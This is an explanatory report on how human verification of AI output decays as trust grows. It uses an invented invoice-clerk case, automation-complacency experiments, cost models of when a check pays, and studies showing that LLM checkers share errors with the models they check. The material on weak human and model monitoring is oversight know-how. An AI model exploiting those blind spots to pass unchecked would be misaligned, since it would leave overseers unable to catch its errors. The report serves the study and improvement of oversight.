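# Overtrust and the loss of verification steps in human-AI teams

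## What verification steps do and how trust removes them

A verification step is an action meant to find an error in completed or proposed work before the error causes harm. A nurse who reads the label on a colleague's infusion bag performs one, and so does a programmer who reads a code change before it goes live. In teams that combine people with AI systems, the system often does most of the work and a person verifies it. People tend to verify less as the system proves reliable, and sometimes their managers drop the step altogether. Verifying less saves effort and is often sensible, but it becomes a hazard when the remaining errors are serious and nobody is in a position to catch them.

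In this invented example, a wholesaler buys an AI system that reads suppliers' invoices, matches each to a purchase order and proposes a payment. A clerk who keyed in invoices by hand for nine years now compares each proposal with the order and the delivery note before releasing the money. In January she finds eleven mistakes, including a wrong tax rate and a credit note booked as a bill. She finds four in February and one in April. Each comparison takes her two minutes, ninety invoices arrive every day, and her manager has meanwhile given her the supplier complaints as well. By summer she compares only the total with the order. By September she mostly just checks whether the row on her screen is green, though she still initials every invoice. In November the finance manager notices that the log contains no corrections since April, and he sets the system to release all payments under €10,000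 automatically.

The clerk's log for the year would be identical whether the system stopped making mistakes in the spring or went on making two or three a month that nobody found.

### Trust, complacency and bias

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. It may not match their trust, because workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability also shape behaviour. The clerk may have trusted the software equally in May and September, but checked it less in September because of the complaints on her desk. A survey of her trust would therefore not show how well she checks.

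Overtrust is trust that exceeds what a system's reliability in the case at hand warrants. Suppose a system gets 998 of every 1,000 domestic invoices right, but only 80 of every 100 credit notes in a foreign currency. If a clerk trusts it according to its average reliability, her trust is about right for nearly everything but far too high for the credit notes. Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely trust matches capability, "resolution" for how finely trust varies as capability varies, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. The clerk's trust is well calibrated on average but lacks specificity, and processing more ordinary invoices will not correct this.

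Automation complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system less than its failures call for. Automation bias means following automated advice, or the absence of an automated warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A clerk makes an omission error when she misses a problem the system did not flag, such as two invoices for the same delivery, and pays both. She makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting the system's proposal to book a credit note as a bill while the correct document is open beside it. When an AI system hands over finished work, one lapse can be both errors, because the draft is itself the advice and its clean appearance, like the absence of a warning, suggests that nothing is wrong.

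Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), treated complacency and bias as overlapping effects of how people distribute attention. A person with several tasks moves attention away from the one a reliable machine seems to be handling and towards those nobody else will do. In the research they reviewed, complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. On this account, the supplier complaints explain why the clerk checked less over the year as much as her opinion of the software does, and telling her to be more careful would help little while the complaints continue.

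All of this is more likely when person and AI agree, outputs fit expectations and recent work has gone well. This state has no settled name, so this report calls it "high coherence". People take it as evidence that the system is right, and to some extent it is. But agreement is weak evidence if the clerk formed her view by reading the system's proposal, and an output can fit expectations merely because it has the right form. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for systematic literature reviews, makes the second point: fluency, responsiveness and confident, well-structured output make an assistant pleasant to use but can also make people feel less need to check. Participants rated the system highly for usability, and a substantial minority were prepared to trust its output without verification. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing (a rank correlation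 of 0.30). None of them had completed a full review with the system, so the study shows only what they said they would accept, and under a real deadline they might check more or less than their answers suggest.

### The trouble with asking a person to monitor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulty. It concerns process plants, where operators had gone from running the process to watching a computer run it. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the firm brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how reliable that check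 is.

Bainbridge also held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. The half-hour figure does not carry over to the clerk, because more happens in an invoice queue than on a dial, but the clerk is also looking for something that rarely appears.

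Doing the work by hand also builds skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not acquire. After nine years at the keyboard, the clerk knows which supplier bills twice when its system crashes, but her successor, who has only ever approved proposals, will not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Users who hand over the work may never learn enough to step in when needed. Experts over-rely on agents too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

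### Three ways to lose a check

A team loses a check when someone with authority abolishes it, when people gradually stop doing it, or when someone keeps doing it without paying attention. All three happened to the clerk within a year, and they leave very different records.

Abolishing a check leaves the clearest trail, with a date, a name, a changed procedure or software setting, and usually a reason. But it also removes later evidence. Once nobody examines invoices under €10,000, errors in them stop reaching the log, and the months after the decision look even cleaner than the months before it. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, and the last of these can describe such decisions. Misuse is an operator's over-reliance on automation, and disuse is an operator's neglect of automation that would help. Abuse occurs when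 designers automate a function, or managers put it into service, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that people are left with whatever the machine doesn't do. The word may be too harsh for the finance manager, who looked only at the number of corrections. His decision could have been good management if he had found out what the clerk's check was still catching and who else would catch it.

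Procedural drift occurs when daily practice gradually departs from the written procedure without anyone deciding that it should. For example, an office manual requires a clerk to compare three documents, but since the summer she has compared only two, leaving out the delivery note. The system's access log has no record of anyone opening the note. Other signs of drift are blank fields, or eighty approvals within four minutes at the end of the afternoon. An auditor can find drift by comparing the manual with these traces, but not by reading the manual alone.

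Such a gap is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove decay. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in how people work as a liability. It calls this variation an indispensable asset and argues that few of the profession's usual remedies, such as training and written procedures, would work without it. A departure from the manual can also be an added check, as when a clerk phones a supplier because a bank account number looks odd.

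The inattentive check is the hardest to detect because it leaves a complete record. Each invoice has initials and a time, just as it would after a careful comparison. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in the operator's log, a classic method of making operators pay attention to a steady process: "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. Participants had been told in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. Of 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome, 43 ended with the defect still in place. In 34 of those 43 (79%), the participant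 rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully people believe they evaluated the work), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to evaluate it) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). An approval log records only a small part of behavioural oversight and nothing about effective oversight. More detailed logs are of limited help. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones. People who caught the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A crude activity monitor would count that time as idle. Eye movements, heart measures and breathing measures did not reliably indicate whether people caught the defect.

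Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code. Participants who caught one defect and missed another also tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. Asking a checker whether an item got more care than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they feel sure. Because these were small laboratory tasks and most participants were intermediate programmers, the miss rate should not be applied to a working team. The poor match between confidence and result is the more useful finding.

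Preliminary interviews with 12 regular users of AI tools suggest how people experience their own inattention. One said they checked the system's work at first, then decided to let it get on with the job once it was doing well. Another said a long exchange with an agent can be mindless when the person only replies "yes", "no" or asks it to fix whatever did not work. Some knew at the time that they were checking too little, while others realised it only after something visibly failed.

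Inattentive checking also makes a verification step more likely to be removed. A manager who sees no corrections for months will reasonably conclude that the step finds nothing, but he cannot tell from the count whether there were no errors or the checker missed them.

### When checking less is right

Reducing verification is not always a mistake. The clerk's full comparison takes three hours a day. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance than without it, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Lee and See give examples of harm from both overtrust and distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated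 controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and a check that keeps stopping good invoices can fall into disuse for the same reason.

It is unclear whether overtrust is more common than undertrust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance more often than over-reliance across human-AI systems, though much depended on context. It also cites physicians who changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestion. Findings pooled across studies cannot establish whether a particular team trusts its system too much or too little, especially when that system has performed very well over the past year.

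The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were low, as a sensible supervisor would advise. But one of them also admitted that, when really busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking.

By December the clerk should have been checking less than in January. Three hours a day is a lot to spend on stationery bills from a supplier the firm has used for ten years. A changed bank account on a large invoice needs more care, but by September she was treating the two alike. Whether she had cut back too far depends on things she could not have learned from her log: how many errors still reached her, what share of them she would have found, what each one cost if she missed it, and whether a supplier, a bank or an auditor would have noticed in time to recover the money.

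## Working out what a check is worth

How many errors leave the team depends on two of the numbers missing from the clerk's log. Let e be the AI's error rate, meaning the share of items that are wrong when they reach the check. Let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors that the checker finds. She misses the remaining 1 − c, so the residual error rate, the share of all items that are wrong and still pass, is

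residual error rate = e(1 − c)

If the AI gets 2% of invoices wrong and the clerk catches 80% of the mistakes, 0.4% of all invoices go out wrong. Suppose the firm then buys a system that gets only 0.5% wrong, and the clerk, who now sees almost nothing but correct proposals, catches 13.6% of the mistakes. Then 0.43% of invoices (0.005 × 0.864) go out wrong, slightly more than before, although the AI makes a quarter as many mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports 13.6% as the rate at which paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command; nobody has measured the rate for invoices. A better system stops helping once the checker's miss rate has grown by the same factor as the AI's error rate has shrunk. Here the factor is four, so the firm is worse off if the clerk catches less than 20% of the mistakes.

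The catch rate can fall that far even if the clerk is just as careful as before. Suppose the new system eliminates only obvious mistakes that she would have caught anyway. Originally, 2% of all invoices were wrong. She caught the errors in 1.6% of all invoices and missed those in 0.4%. If the system eliminates the errors in 1.5%, then 0.5% are still wrong. She catches 0.1% and still misses 0.4%, so her catch rate drops to 20%.

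A sensible checker would also check less thoroughly as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, but with diminishing returns. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to put right if it escapes. A checker who knows the AI's true error rate and wants to minimise total time would spend about twelve minutes per draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and about four minutes when 2% are. The share of errors caught falls from 92% to 58%, so the residual error rate is 0.85% in both cases. The better AI saves time, but quality starts to improve only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking takes more time than it saves.

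All of that assumes the checker knows the error rate. If she thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, and at least 8.5% of drafts are wrong, she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 once someone has dealt with the escaped errors. If she thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is, she loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When 30% of drafts were wrong but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% were, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases. When told the true rate, it let none through. The reviewer was also told how much time a lookup takes and how much time an error wastes, so the result is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how a clerk would behave.

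### Whether the check pays

A check is worth keeping if the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. Let L be the loss from one uncaught error and k the cost of checking one item. The rule is then to keep the check when

e × c × L > k

L should be the net loss, excluding what the firm would have spent repairing the error anyway and what a bank or supplier would have helped it recover later.

Suppose the clerk's time costs €30 an hour, so a two-minute comparison costs €1. One large invoice in 2,000 carries a fraudulent change of bank account, she spots 60% of these, and each one she misses costs the firm €15,000 after recoveries. Checking a large invoice is therefore worth 0.0005 × 0.6 × €15,000, or €4.50. Errors are ten times as common in stationery bills (0.5%) and she catches 80% of them, but the average mistake costs only €40, so checking a bill is worth 16 cents. She should check the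 large invoices and skip the stationery bills, even though the AI makes far more mistakes on the stationery.

These values describe the check as she actually performs it. If by September she spots only 10% of the changed accounts, her check on a large invoice is worth 75 cents and no longer covers its cost. The firm should stop paying for a check done this way, but large invoices still need checking, because a careful look is still worth €4.50.

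The burden of checking is easy to underestimate. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of review work, includes the delay that a check causes to everything else in the reviewer's queue, so review is worthwhile for a busy team only at a higher risk of error. For the clerk, the delayed work is the supplier complaints. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, compares the effort of checking an output with the effort of producing it. Where checking takes much less effort, as when software copies fields from a form, a tool is worthwhile even if someone reviews everything. In work that consists mostly of judgement, checking can take nearly as much effort as deciding, and full review then uses up the saving.

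Checkers also stop items that were right. If f is the share of correct items the clerk stops by mistake and a is the cost of sorting one out, the rule becomes

e × c × L > k + (1 − e) × f × a

Suppose she wrongly queries 2% of good invoices, at €15 each for the phone call and the late payment. That adds 30 cents per invoice, which does not change the decision on large invoices. But with one fraud in 2,000 invoices and a 60% catch rate, she queries about 67 good invoices for every fraudulent one she stops, which changes how the job feels and may well lead her to doubt her own suspicions.

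A check does harm when the reviewer changes right answers to wrong ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated an environmental AI system that referred its uncertain cases to a reviewer. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time. For review to help, a reviewer who overrules the AI has to be more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, and good average accuracy does not guarantee that.

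*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule that can account for such mistakes. Review is worthwhile when the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the share of items still wrong after review. If r includes the errors that reviewers introduce, they don't need to be counted separately. The paper is purely theoretical, but it lists what a firm would need to measure, including how often reviewers accept wrong output and how often they "correct" right output.

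A check's value also depends on how often the errors it finds are fixed correctly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main American food-assistance programme, with an AI flagging suspect cases and people correcting them. One flag in five was false. AI-guided review met the study's target in 21 jurisdictions when reviewers fixed every real error they were shown, and in 17 when they fixed 60%. Failed corrections also took up review time. If the clerk notices 80% of errors but correctly fixes only 80% of those, her real catch rate is 64%.

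### "It never finds anything"

The finance manager could not tell whether the AI was excellent or the clerk was inattentive, because either would lead to few catches. The number of catches depends on e × c, where e is the AI's error rate and c is the share of errors the clerk catches.

Suppose a checker goes through 300 items and finds nothing. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, says that if an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Here the event is a catch, so its rate, e × c, is below about 1%. If e × c were exactly 1%, the chance of getting through 300 items without a catch would be only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300). The bound applies to the product, and many different pairs of e and c satisfy it.

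| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Chance of no catches in 300 items | Errors released, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 76% | 0.03 |
| 2% | 5% | 74% | 5.7 |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | 30 |
| 2% | 80% | under 1% | 1.2 |

An empty log makes the last row very unlikely, but it cannot be used to tell the excellent AI in the top row from the mediocre AI and inattentive checker in the row below, which together release 190 times as many errors.

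A longer record does not solve the problem. Between May and October the clerk approved about 11,300 invoices without a correction, which puts e × c below roughly 0.03%. Her catch rate must have been under about 20% if the system was still making two or three mistakes a month, but it could have been anything if the system was making none. Telling these cases apart requires measuring e or c separately, for instance by planting known errors and counting how many she catches.

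An empty log can still show that a check *as performed* is not worth its cost, because the keep-or-cut rule uses the same product, but the clean record must cover at least 3L/k items. That is 120 stationery bills or 45,000 large invoices. The firm takes about two years to receive 45,000 invoices of all sizes. Three hundred clean items are therefore very weak evidence about a check that guards against a rare and expensive error. Lonkar adds that invoices built on one supplier's template are not independent trials, so the true requirement is higher.

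Finding no errors in many briefs is good evidence of a low error rate when the check is known to work. In Lijo's experiment, a program compared the figures in each brief with the official company filings and found that 140 AI-written briefs without planted errors were entirely correct. That puts the model's error rate below 2.1%, on the generous assumption that the briefs were independent. Under the costs set in the experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so a firm with those costs could have skipped the review.

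### What agreement shows

Agreement with the AI means less when the person has read its answer first, and simple arithmetic shows how much less.

If an AI gets a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, a person gets it right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. They therefore agree in 74% of cases, and when they agree they are right 97.3% of the time (72 out of 74), a large improvement on either alone.

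Now suppose the person copies the AI's answer in 70% of cases and works independently in the rest. The person and the AI agree and are right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 72% = 84.6% of cases. They agree and are wrong in 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%. When they agree, they are right 91.8% of the time, barely better than the AI's 90% alone. The person now contradicts the AI on 24% of its errors, down from 80%.

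Copying also makes the team look better. Agreement rises from 74% of cases to 92%, and there are far fewer arguments. Daniel Kahneman argued in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that people's confidence in a judgement depends more on how coherent a story they can construct than on the quality or quantity of the evidence behind it. An AI answer, a person who agrees with it and a file that contains nothing contradictory make a coherent story, even when the person agreed because they had read the AI's answer. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had written in 1974 that overlapping information makes people more confident in their predictions but makes the predictions less accurate. This coherence may therefore make a team most confident when its second opinion is worth least.

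Copying can be partial and hard to notice. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models safety engineers who look for hazards after reading an AI's list. In the model, reading the list first narrows what they think of, they spend most of their time verifying what is on it, and they doubt any hazard that only they have noticed. With an analyst who finds 85% of hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%, the formulas give 68% when the analyst reviews the AI's list. They give 88% when people and AI work separately and then combine their results, but that figure assumes three analysts instead of one. With one analyst, it drops to 84%, which is still well above 68% but no better than the analyst working without AI. The inputs are illustrative guesses.

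Some measurements do show people copying the AI's answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with help from a fact-checking AI. People relied on the AI too much when the screen showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only the search results and quoted evidence.

The AI can also follow the person's judgment. A clerk who types "this one looks fine, doesn't it?" has revealed which answer she expects. Siddique uses the term "reverse anchoring" for a version of this in which an AI that receives the analyst's hazard list may search only within the analyst's way of dividing up the problem. In the model, an AI that searches freely raises the share of hazards found from 85% to about 92%, while a fully anchored one adds nothing, so its agreement only repeats the analyst's own opinion.

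Two checkers can make the same mistake without copying each other if both rely on the same source. Suppose a fraudster has already changed a supplier's bank account in the firm's own database. The clerk and the AI both compare the invoice with that record, both find a match, and the money goes to the fraudster. A phone call to the supplier would help catch this, but a third comparison with the database would not.

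### Using a second AI as the checker

Many teams have a second AI model check the first. This avoids human fatigue and boredom, but the two models may well make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

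Later measurements also found that models often make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%).

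By a standard formula, the verdicts of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. The correct answer was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The annotators disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

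In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If one model verifies another's answers, each is wrong 8% of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second model catches about 40% of the first one's errors. It would catch 92% if their errors were independent.

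Weaker models shared far fewer errors with these strong ones (a correlation of 0.07), which suggests using a weaker but different model as the checker. Based on the study's averages, such a model would disagree with about 55% of the strong model's errors. It would also disagree with about a third of the strong model's correct answers, because it is often wrong itself. A second strong model would disagree with about 4% of them. The better choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of strong and weak models carried the most independent information, but on this test the three strong models alone reached the right verdict slightly more often (93.3% against 91.5%).

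### Testing a published calculation

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, February 2026) makes the most optimistic case for joint checking. It responds to a benchmark that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the relevant figure is the share of hazards that both the person and the AI miss. If a researcher finds 80% of hazards, the AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The researcher alone would miss 20%, so even a mediocre AI removes more than two thirds of the misses.

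The multiplication is right, and the argument against judging an AI in isolation is a good one. But the calculation assumes that the researcher, who finds 80% of hazards when working alone, will still find 80% when working with an AI. If the researcher's rate falls to x, the pair misses 0.3 × (1 − x) of hazards, which equals the original 20% when x is one third. A researcher whose rate falls to 33% because the AI usually finds the hazards is therefore no safer with the AI than without it. In the paper's case of a weaker AI that finds 60%, the gain disappears once the researcher's rate falls to 50%, which is the rate the paper assumes for a tired person on a night shift.

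The 6% joint miss rate also assumes that the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently. Some hazards are hard for everyone, and a correlation of only 0.3 between the two sets of misses would raise the rate to about 11.5%. If the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses, the rate stays at 20%. The gain also depends on the researcher acting on the AI's warnings. If the researcher dismisses half of the warnings about hazards they had missed, the pair misses 13%. Radpour acknowledges most of this, warning that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts and that uncritical deference to wrong output is the most dangerous case. However, the rates in the calculation are assumptions, and its table includes none of these effects.

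The method also suits some tasks better than others. In a search for hazards, the team can act if either the researcher or the AI notices a problem, such as static electricity near a solvent. But when the two give conflicting yes-or-no verdicts, somebody has to decide who is right. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and a majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. If their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have been right on 97.6%. The researchers let the AI decide wherever it was confident and gave the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people, who did better than the AI on those. Combined accuracy was 89.3%, which was 1.6 percentage points higher than the AI alone but well short of 97.6%.

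## How checking declines as automation proves reliable

The share of a machine's errors that a person catches depends partly on how the machine has performed so far. Psychologists have studied this since the early 1990s in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where they can choose when the machine fails and record what people did just before. Many of the participants were students who used a system for only a few hours, so the experiments are better evidence of how checking fails than of how often it fails at work.

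### Missing what the machine missed

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to step in if the system missed a fault. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse at spotting its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable.

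The participants could evidently see the failures when nothing else needed their attention. The study also compared steady with changing reliability, rather than high with low reliability. A system that makes the same modest number of mistakes every week might make its checker as complacent as an excellent system would.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer's help. Those who had only their instruments performed better. Volunteers with the computer made both omission and commission errors, and followed wrong advice even when their instruments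 contradicted it.

In a later experiment, *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people had to detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. People with a decision aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Looking at the right data and missing the fault

A person who misses a failure may never have looked, or may have looked and not noticed it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, could distinguish the two because their simulation hid each important reading until someone clicked on it. Participants supervised a space capsule's life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on and a computer aid named the cause. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings a person had consulted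 before accepting a diagnosis.

For each type of fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The easiest faults required two readings, and others required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system to see how it responded.

Their first experiment had 56 engineering students, all of whom had already learned to diagnose faults by hand. Fourteen worked without the aid. The researchers told the other 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, over about two hours, and got the nineteenth wrong.

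The students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share held steady, though over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. Yet 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Only 7 of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened everything they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

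Students who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when a reading did not fit, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. On the earlier faults, when the aid was right, both groups had spent about the same time on each reading, so a supervisor could not have predicted from the logged times who would miss the later mistake.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it, six of them without opening all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one person had noticed the contradiction and followed the aid anyway, and he could give no clear reason.

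Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A memory test cannot fully establish it, because people who have just accepted a diagnosis may remember a reading that fits it instead of the one they saw. But forgetting alone probably doesn't explain the result, since only 4 of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked. In the invoice office, the equivalent would be a clerk who opens the delivery note, looks at "40 boxes" and initials an invoice for 60.

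The aid still improved the students' overall results. Aided students correctly diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults and about 98% of all 19, while the unaided group scored about 91% on both measures. A firm that counts errors would keep the aid, and would be right to, unless the one fault that people now miss costs far more than the several they used to get wrong.

### Why people check less

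The most obvious reason people check automation less is that it has worked well for them so far. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which good advice raises trust, people check less because they trust the system, and they check even less when nothing goes wrong. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, likewise link complacency to a long trouble-free period before the first failure.

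The second Berlin experiment supports this only in part. Students whose aid had not yet failed reported rising trust over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more mistakes either. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and five of 44 when it came after twenty. People may form most of their trust in the first few cases, which here included practice runs with an aid that was always right. The clerk's slower decline may have had other causes, or such a decline may take longer than an afternoon to appear.

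Both the 1993 cockpit experiment and the later review by Parasuraman and Manzey indicate that competing work is another reason people check less. The students in Berlin also had two secondary tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even with no machine involved, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner when targets were rare, because nearly every search found nothing. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people could still tell rare targets from clutter about as well as common ones,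 but needed more evidence before reporting one.

Researchers dispute how much of this comes from hasty responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer and found that the extra misses largely disappeared, which suggests that people had noticed many of the rare targets just after pressing the wrong key. Wolfe's group later found that some kinds of rare target remained hard to find even when people could correct themselves. Reading an invoice is different from searching an image, so the 30% figure does not apply to invoices. If the effect itself does apply, replacing an AI that gets 2% of invoices wrong with one that gets 0.5% wrong will lower the share of errors a clerk catches, even if the clerk distrusts both.

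Checking also takes effort, and that effort seems wasted when the AI is usually right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) by randomly giving 181 professional recruiters AI assistance of differing quality as they assessed job applications. Compared with recruiters who had the worse AI, those with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, followed its recommendations more often and made less accurate assessments. Experienced recruiters accounted for much of the effect.

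This outcome is worse than Lijo's model predicts for someone who sensibly cuts back on checking. But a recruiter does not bear the consequences of a bad hire, so checking less may have been reasonable for the recruiter and bad for the employer.

The effort a check takes also affects whether people complete it. In the first Berlin experiment, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps for the hardest. One group's aid carried out the whole repair once they approved it. It gave the same diagnoses as the other versions, but these students took about 21 seconds to issue a repair order, compared with about 28 in the other aided groups. On the hardest faults, they usually looked at the readings but tended to skip the adjustments that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. They never had to make such adjustments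 during a repair, and apparently stopped making them to check a diagnosis as well.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch should look at a reliable one only occasionally, at a rate that depends on how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. Suppose the best policy is to glance at a gauge every two minutes, and each fault shows for 30 seconds. A person who follows the policy will miss three faults in four. Moray and Inagaki would call this monitoring "eutactic", meaning optimal. They would call someone who looks more often sceptical, and only someone who looks less often complacent.

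The objection weakens any conclusion from the 1993 cockpit experiment, which measured detected failures without first establishing how often participants should have looked. It also fits some of the later data, in which the students in Berlin gave up readings that were merely useful and kept the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as an optimisation. People can also rely too little on a good aid. In the two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people working with an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

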